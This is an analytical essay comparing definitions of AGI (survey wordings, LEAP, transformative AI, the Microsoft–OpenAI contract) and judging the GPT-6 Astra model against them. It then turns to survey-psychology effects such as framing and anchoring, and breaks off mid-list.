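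The same surveys contain a similar question about the full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines without human help could do it better than human workers and at lower cost, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. The question includes the same jury exemption and instruction to think of feasibility, not adoption. The main difference is that the FAOL definition is about occupations and the other is about tasks, but the distinction is blurred because Grace and colleagues call a whole occupation "the task" in its last line.

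"Feasible" needs its own definition. For 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, the survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, implement it in less than a year. A respondent who applied that definition to HLMI could date it to a time before anyone had built the machines. The FAOL definition supports the same reading because it refers to machines that "could be built". Someone checking such a forecast would have no machines to test and would have to judge what a lab could have done.

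### The LEAP definition

A more recent definition deals with several of these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition for the round of April and May 2026. AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

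- It can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Its inference cost, meaning the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

The human standard is performance in 2025. If the year weren't fixed, accountants who became twice as productive by using AI would raise the standard that AI had to meet. The definition is strict in covering every occupation but lenient in requiring only 90% of the tasks in each. Suppose there are 500 desk occupations. A system that meets the standard on 90% of the tasks in all 500 qualifies, but one that meets it on every task in 499 occupations and on 85% in the last doesn't, although it can do more.

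A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, dating its arrival to the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Among 10,000 translators, about 1,000 are in the top tenth and only one is the best, so this definition requires a much more skilled machine. It is looser in other respects, because it sets no cost limit and allows a system to fail completely at a few occupations. The article presents the panel's forecasts as answers to the longer wording, so a reader who relies on the footnote will mistake which event was forecast.

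### Definitions by effect

Another approach defines AI by its consequences rather than the tasks it can do. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI". Sarma and colleagues paraphrase his definition as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra developed the idea in a 2020 model for Open Philanthropy that used trends in computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

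Forecasters often make the definition measurable by replacing the comparison with a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years; at 30% a year it would double in less than three. Sarma and colleagues mention another common version, the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour, as if it were interchangeable with the first. The two are different events, because programs could take over more than half of all office work while growth rose only modestly, if building sites, farms and hospitals still ran at the old pace.

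Transformative AI doesn't have to be general. A system that could only do science might transform the economy without being able to care for children, and Karnofsky later wrote about a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" as a route to transformation. Conversely, machines that could do every task would not be transformative if they stayed in the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software can spread almost at once and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But reorganising a factory around a chatbot is much harder than starting to use one, so ChatGPT's early user count is weak evidence of how soon AI would affect growth.

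Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and mathematics. It can use the same tools as a remote worker, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers can run millions of copies, each thinking and acting perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

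Unlike the others, this description includes a number of copies. A million artificial Nobel laureates working at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. A forecaster who expects one such system, working at human speed, in 2028 might not expect a million faster ones until enough computing power exists to run them.

### Comparing the clauses

The table sets out what each definition requires. "Not excluded" means that the wording doesn't mention physical work but would normally cover it.

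| Definition | Physical work | Share of work | Human comparator | Cost limit | Possible or in use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | included | the jobs people ordinarily do | acceptable performance | none | possible | nobody named |
| OpenAI's charter | not excluded | most economically valuable work | "humans" | none | possible | nobody named |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | not excluded | most professions | a typical human | none | possible | nobody named |
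| AI Impacts' HLMI | not excluded | every task | "human workers" | below human cost | possible | nobody named |
| AI Impacts' FAOL | not excluded | every occupation | "human workers" | below human cost | possible | nobody named |
| LEAP's AGI | excluded | at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | 5 times human cost | commercially available | a majority of the panel |
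| Transformative AI | no requirement | no requirement | none | none | in use, with very large effects | nobody named |
| Amodei's powerful AI | only through equipment that a computer controls | most relevant fields | a Nobel Prize winner | none | possible | nobody named |

The definitions differ in how much a system can cost to run. If a lawyer's hour costs $100, a program that does the same work for $300 passes LEAP's cost test, which allows up to $500, but fails the one for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, which requires less than $100. If running costs halved every year, a system that had only just met LEAP's limit would need a little over two years to meet the HLMI limit. The charter's definition sets no cost limit, so a system that cost $100,000 an hour could still be AGI.

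Physical work probably makes a larger difference. A system that did all desk work very well but couldn't repair a leaking pipe could meet LEAP's definition, which covers only mainly non-physical occupations. It would fail the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which includes physical tasks. Anyone who expects robots to lag well behind software should therefore forecast an earlier date for LEAP's AGI than for HLMI.

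HLMI in the AI Impacts sense could exist years before LEAP's AGI. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can do desk work, and they also meet LEAP's standards of skill and cost if "human workers" includes the best tenth of them. But LEAP requires a system that customers can buy, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a developer might keep its best system to itself for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. Neither event strictly implies the other, so someone who expects HLMI first hasn't necessarily contradicted themselves.

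LEAP's forecasters also have to predict whether more than half of the panel will vote before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, in what year. A forecaster who is sure that a suitable system will be on sale in 2040, but expects the other panelists to need five years to be convinced, should answer 2045. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, this one has an outcome even if the evidence is disputed, but the forecasts partly measure what people think of one another's judgement.

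### One name for two events

Two surveys use the name HLMI for different conditions, so it is easy to attach one survey's wording to the other's results. Sarma and colleagues do this in their review of AGI forecasting. Their summary correctly describes the HLMI of recent expert surveys as machines that outperform people at every task. But in the chapter on forecasting methods, they explain HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's phrase about most professions and a typical human. They do so while reporting that answers moved by more than 69 years when the question was about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. They credit this result to Grace and colleagues, whose HLMI question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

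This mistake would lead a reader to conclude that AI researchers don't expect machines to do most professions as well as a typical human until the middle of the century. Grace and colleagues' pooled median of 2047 is for a harder event, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines could also do most professions as well as a typical human, so respondents with consistent views would date the easier event to 2047 at the latest, and probably earlier.

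The wording that Sarma and colleagues quote also makes the 69-year gap look less strange than it is. It would be reasonable to expect a long wait between machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person and machines that do every job better and more cheaply. But the actual questions were about "every task" and "every occupation", which should need hardly any wait between them, so Grace and colleagues call their result surprising. Sarma and colleagues offer the gap as evidence of a framing effect. It wouldn't support that claim if the questions had used the wording they quote. The actual wording makes it better evidence, though the two questions still differ in other ways.

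Differing definitions also make forecasts hard to compare over time. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for HLMI, and in 2023 the AI Impacts respondents gave 2047. The later group was dating a much harder achievement, so the later median doesn't necessarily mean that experts became slightly more pessimistic over a decade of rapid progress. The samples also differed. Müller and Bostrom approached conference participants, members of a Greek AI association and the most cited authors in the field, while Grace and colleagues, who ran the AI Impacts survey, wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading venues.

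Sarma and colleagues say that language models wrote most of their text, and they list conflated concepts among the errors they found in the drafts. This error may have come from a model, but a person could easily have made it too. Such errors can affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

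### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Under their agreement, as Willison describes it, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public as an exhibit in a court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

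This is nearly the charter's wording, but the charter uses the plural "systems". A hundred specialised programs that together outperformed people at most valuable work could therefore meet the charter's definition but not the contract's, if no single program came close on its own. Neither document defines "most", which is a problem for the contract because rights worth billions of dollars depend on it.

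OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents about the agreement that OpenAI had distributed to investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure rests on The Information's account of the documents.

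The threshold made sense as a commercial term, since Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology was able to pay the early investors in full. It is an odd measure of AI, because profit depends on competitors as well as on ability. Suppose only OpenAI had a system that could do all office work. It could charge high prices and might well be able to earn $100 billion. If three rivals released equally good systems the next day, competition could drive prices down almost to the cost of electricity and chips, and OpenAI's unchanged system might no longer meet the test. Because the test was about the ability to earn the money, somebody would also have had to estimate future profits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

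In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Neither company was a neutral judge, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply or the names of its members.

Less now depended on the answer. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would cover models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology. Several other terms still turned on AGI:

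- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, lasted until AGI.
- The agreement to share revenue lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

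In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. OpenAI's announcement of an amended agreement on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention AGI or the panel. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

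Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone, and *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the panel and any duty to announce AGI are gone too. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say this explicitly, but its terms fit that reading. Microsoft's exclusivity has ended, and the revenue share now has a fixed end date and a cap. The announcement doesn't mention the right to research methods, the only other right that the October terms had tied to the panel's verdict.

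## One system judged by several definitions

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after it announced the amended agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived. When reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept", according to StudioMeyer, a company blog. His reply supports Willison's inference that the AGI clause no longer applies. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said without hedging that AGI had arrived, and several researchers denied it. Since they were all judging the same model, Astra is a good case for seeing how much of the dispute comes from definitions.

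### The claims and the denials

Brockman hedged on whether Astra was AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters "I think it might be about this model" and ending the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

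Huang wrote on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." He gave no definition, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. He was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. The chief executive had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

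Huang had already declared in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had arrived, and that time he gave a definition, though a weak one. R&D World reports that he would count an AI agent as AGI if it created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. In 2023 he had described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, and he expected it within five years, according to "Inteligența artificială generală a sosit", an article on the Romanian news site HotNews. His 2026 announcements don't show that this forecast came true early, because the forecast was about a different event.

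Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of changing his own standard. He had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten abilities, but he judged Astra by ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, lists some of these tasks:

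- writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- laughing at the right moments in a film
- mastering a new video game within hours

Very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay, so Forrester's complaint has some merit. But it doesn't support Huang's claim that AGI has arrived, because nobody can check that claim if he won't define AGI.

Some people think AGI arrived years before the announcement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI already existed, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. He thinks predicting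 the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

Musser objects that language doesn't work this way in people, who can lose the ability to speak after brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. His objection is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, and it doesn't contradict Agüera y Arcas, who makes no claim about efficiency. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Neither Astra nor the early language models qualify as AGI by his standard.

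### Two scores on one test

Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the third of the ARC tests, which he called "now saturated". ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published its own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first two tests used still puzzles, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The test measures whether players finish and how many actions they take. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

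An AI model plays through a harness, which is software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize used two. With its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the only things Astra can carry forward are the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that Astra can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers:

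| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The most commonly quoted scores, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the other, are the best results on each and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort on both, the scores differ by 36 percentage points. Effort matters a great deal on the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly at all on the other. Given these results, a forecasting question on whether any AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would resolve as "no" with the Standard harness and "yes" with the other, and it would have no clear answer if it didn't name a harness.

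ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra does not yet meet that criterion. But the human players could remember their earlier moves, while Astra on the Standard harness had only its notes. The players also had no notepad, so neither harness gives the model exactly the same conditions as a person. Burnell and colleagues, who want to test AI systems together with their built-in tools, would presumably prefer the Provider Adapter. Brockman presumably would too, since he told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores its memories inside the model or on a scratchpad.

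ARC Prize doesn't treat even the higher score as proof of AGI. It wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it had warned when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not be proof. It therefore can't easily be accused of changing its standard after seeing the result. It does admit that it wrongly predicted AI would keep needing more actions than people. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

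### Astra against the definitions

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) is a useful list, but some entries need correcting or qualifying. It reports the 96% figure without mentioning that Astra achieved it on the more favourable harness. It also attributes the sentence "For me personally, I do think we're there" to Brockman's interview with Stratechery, but the interview text doesn't contain it, and StudioMeyer places the remark in the press briefing. The entry for the Turing test is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the evidence came from earlier models.

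Some of the evidence on both sides of the dispute comes from models other than Astra. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. On the sceptical side, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify and had to supervise it for three hours.

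The evidence about Astra itself consists mostly of test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These scores are hard to apply to most definitions of AGI, because 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, for example, doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than an office worker.

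| Definition | Evidence about Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality at any level of ability (Agüera y Arcas) | It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Nothing | Met, as it was by earlier models |
| Turing test | Results from earlier models | A trial of Astra with a stated length and stated judges | Probably met for short chats |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None | A score that someone can compute, and a mark for human level | No answer possible |
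| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, with OpenAI's memory features | Open-ended tasks, and a comparable result on the Standard harness | Not shown |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | High scores in mathematics and computer use | An agreed list of tasks and the scores of skilled adults | Plausible but not shown |
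| Full marks in ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None, although GPT-5 scored 57% | A score for Astra, especially for storing new memories | Not shown |
| Most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) or most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | Scores on computer tasks | Comparisons with workers, and a way to measure "most" | Not shown |
| Every task or occupation, better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | Scores well short of 100% on some computer tasks | Physical work, and many other tasks | Almost certainly not met |
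| Every mainly non-physical occupation (LEAP) | It is on sale | Comparisons with top professionals in each occupation, running costs and the panel's vote | Not shown |
| Transformative AI | No sign of a jump in economic growth | Effects on the scale of the industrial revolution | Not met so far |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Near-perfect score on very hard mathematics | Results in most other fields and on tasks lasting weeks, and the number of copies | Not shown |
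| A billion-dollar app (Huang in March 2026) | None | An app or company of that value built by Astra | Not shown |
| At least eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Quick learning of simple games, which resembles one of the tasks | Results on the tasks themselves | Not shown |

Most of the verdicts are "not shown" rather than "not met", because either nobody has published the necessary comparison or the definition doesn't say what the comparison would be. OpenAI's charter, for example, doesn't define "most". OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, which humans this meant and what the systems would be smarter at.

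The definitions also differ in which failures would disqualify a system. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. If he is right, Astra fails any definition that requires every task. It could still meet one that requires only most tasks, because a system might outperform people at most paid work and still fail at a child's puzzle.

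Transformative AI is easier to check than most of the others because its effects should appear in economic statistics. Halperin suggests watching real interest rates (rates minus inflation), because investors who expected much faster growth would demand higher returns. By his rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on AI infrastructure, but he would expect a far larger rise if investors believed in growth of 10% a year. Roytburg also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests the releases disappointed investors. But interest rates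 reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong about such an unfamiliar technology.

### The case for dropping the term

If one model can meet some definitions of AGI and fail others, perhaps people should stop using the term, as Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI*. They say that AGI has no precise meaning and that people define it in ways that suit their own economic arrangements. They also think belief in AGI diverts money and attention from better uses. Another 2025 paper has a similar complaint as its title, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

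The definitions conflict, which is a reason to say which one is meant, but the conflict does not show that all of them are useless. The United States government publishes six measures of unused labour, which differ in whether they count people who have given up looking for work or who want more hours. The figures can be far apart in the same month, yet economists still talk about unemployment and name the measure when the difference matters. This comparison makes the AGI definitions look slightly more usable than they are, since statisticians can calculate all six measures, while nobody can yet calculate most of the results in the table.

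Some people also gain from the definitions they use, or from using none. The profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft suited investors, and Huang's announcement advertised his own chips. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money. But OpenAI has kept its charter's demanding definition, which nobody has shown Astra to meet. Its official account didn't use the term AGI at the launch, according to The Next Web, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Critics can have a stake too, as Marcus does in his bet with Brundage. A motive is a reason to check someone's claim about Astra more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

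The charge that the idea of AGI misdirects research and public policy is the most serious and the hardest to test. Hanna and Bender blame promises of AGI for helping to motivate Stargate, the huge data-centre project announced in January 2025, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. They also give examples of people who expect technology to solve social problems, such as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested using AI to tackle traffic and homelessness. But Newsom was talking about AI, not AGI, so dropping the term AGI would not have stopped him. The examples also don't show what governments and investors would have done if nobody had spoken of AGI.

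Marcus offers a different argument about research. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules, and he told an audience at the Royal Society that "maybe we don't need AGI right now", as R&D World reports. AlphaFold shows that narrow systems can be very valuable, but it is weak evidence that pursuing AGI crowds them out, because it came from Google DeepMind, which has aimed at AGI since its early days. To show that the goal does harm overall, someone would have to compare what laboratories with and without it achieve for the same money.

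### Vague borders

A concept can be useful even if its border is vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but many men are clearly bald or clearly not. AGI has clear cases too. A pocket calculator is not AGI under any definition in the table that yields an answer. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people, and learned new skills as quickly as they do, would qualify under nearly all the definitions based on ability. So people who disagree about Astra can still agree about what would be closer to AGI or further from it.

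Researchers could use such a loose term for so long because, as Bostrom points out, definitions mattered little while AGI was far off. Even before Astra, he told TRT World that the leading AI systems were general, but had weaknesses in long tasks and physical work that kept them from fully replacing human labour. This description is more informative than a yes or no, and someone who rejected the label AGI could still agree with it.

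Vagueness causes more trouble when a decision depends on where the line falls. No regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI, as the computer scientist Pei Wang says in the same article, but it doesn't have to. "Adult" is also a vague word, so legislators choose an age, usually 18, although people mature gradually. They can draw a line for AGI in the same way. So can survey designers, provided that they print it next to the question and don't later report the answers as forecasts of AGI in general.

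## Why wording and response scales change answers

When a definition is printed next to the question, respondents know which event to forecast, but they still have to come up with a number. Hardly anyone already has in mind a probability that machines will do every task by 2045. Most respondents work one out as they read, so the question's wording and the answer format can both affect the result.

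### Four steps to an answer

*The Psychology of Survey Response*, by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, divides answering into four steps, according to Effortmark's *Book review*: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Suppose a survey asks an AI researcher how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. She first has to decide what the question means, and may take "every task" to mean only office work, or to include surgery and plumbing. She then recalls whatever seems relevant, which will probably be chatbots if the previous questions were about them. From this she forms a judgment, which may be no more precise than "probably before I retire". Finally, she has to turn that judgment into a number of years.

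Wording can affect any of these steps. It may change which event she forecasts at the first step, and it produces a framing effect at the later ones.

*The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) still finds this model useful but says it neglects motivation and social context. Busy people may settle for the first answer that seems good enough. People also tend to treat a questionnaire as a conversation and assume that everything the researcher put in it is relevant.

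Two questions can get different answers even if they amount to the same thing. In an experiment published in 1941, 62% of Americans said "no" when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated this experiment and others with 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). The gap between "allow" and "forbid" was statistically significant in 35 of the 36 samples, and larger overall than in 1941.

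### What people infer from the options

In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Others chose from a scale that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". Both scales show whether someone watches more than two and a half hours, but fewer people reported doing so on the first scale.

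The original samples in *Response scales* were small, with 132 adults in one experiment and 79 employees in another. Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,899 people and found almost the same effect, a Cohen's *d* of 0.49 compared with 0.50 in the original. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups relative to the spread of individual answers, and psychologists conventionally consider a value of about 0.5 medium-sized. An effect of about this size would appear if 19% of one group and 41% of the other reported heavy viewing.

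Schwarz (1991) explains that people who tick an option may be estimating where they stand relative to other people. They assume that the scale covers the normal range and that its middle is typical. A woman who has never counted her hours of television, but thinks she watches slightly more than average, will tick an option just above the middle. That option is one and a half to two hours on the low scale and three and a half to four on the high scale.

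The AGI-11 survey had a scale like this. The middle of its five options was 2050–2099, so someone without a firm view could take the second half of the century as the moderate answer. If the options had been before 2015, 2015–2019, 2020–2024, 2025–2029 and 2030 or later, the same person might have taken the early 2020s as moderate. But the scale can't have swayed everyone towards the middle, because nearly half the respondents chose the first option.

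### Numbers seen beforehand

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they saw beforehand, even if that number is arbitrary. This is called anchoring. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the exact percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The medians differed by 20 points, which is 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors. Psychologists call this proportion the anchoring index.

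Professionals aren't immune. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house in Tucson, Arizona, which an official appraisal had valued at $135,000. Every agent received the same ten-page packet of information, except that the listing price varied. The agents then estimated the house's appraised value:

| Listing price | Average estimate of the appraised value |
|---|---|
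| $119,900 | $114,204 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

The estimates rose by $14,550 across a $30,000 range of listing prices, an index of about 49%. Most of the rise came between the two lowest prices. A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% among estate agents. A listing price is less arbitrary than a wheel of fortune because the seller may know something about the house, so an agent could reasonably give it some weight. But only one agent in ten in the Tucson study named it among the three main considerations, so most either didn't notice its influence or didn't want to admit it.

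Plous's own experiment is closer to forecasts of AGI, because it concerned an event that had never happened. Between 1985 and 1987 he surveyed more than 2,000 people about the chances of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before giving an estimate, some people said whether the chances were greater or less than 1%, others said whether they were greater or less than 90% or 99%, and a third group saw no number. Compared with the third group, the first gave lower estimates and the second gave higher ones. Neither people's familiarity with nuclear issues nor their worry about war made a significant difference.

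The Many Labs project also replicated anchoring. Klein and colleagues gave people a high or a low number before asking them to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago. The effect was large for all four quantities (*d* between 1.17 and 2.42) and significant in all 36 samples.

Most questions about AGI contain numbers. Grace and colleagues used two question formats, one that shows respondents three time spans and another that shows them three probabilities. Anchoring on these numbers is one possible reason the two formats produce different answers.

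### Naming the parts

People usually judge an event to be more likely when the question names its parts. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident", although they are the same event. Tversky and Derek Koehler called this unpacking and built a theory around it in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. If $H$ is the description in question and $A$ is the alternative, the judged probability is

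$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where $s$, the support, measures how strong the evidence for a description seems at that moment. Suppose that "AGI arrives by 2040" has a support of 3 for some forecaster and "AGI doesn't arrive by 2040" a support of 7. She answers 30%. Now the question names three routes: larger language models, a new learning method, or anything else. If these have supports of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 4 and her answer rises to 4/11, or 36%. If the question instead lists the things that could prevent AGI, such as a shortage of chips or a government ban, the support for the alternative might rise from 7 to 9. Her answer would then fall to 3/12, or 25%.

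Doctors also give a set of possibilities more probability when each one is listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses added. "None of the above" on the short list covered the same possibilities as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list, so the totals should have matched. Instead, they averaged 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

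In another of their experiments, the options were periods of time, as they often are in forecasts of AGI. Each of 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had had a heart attack, and estimated the probability of one outcome. The average answers were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
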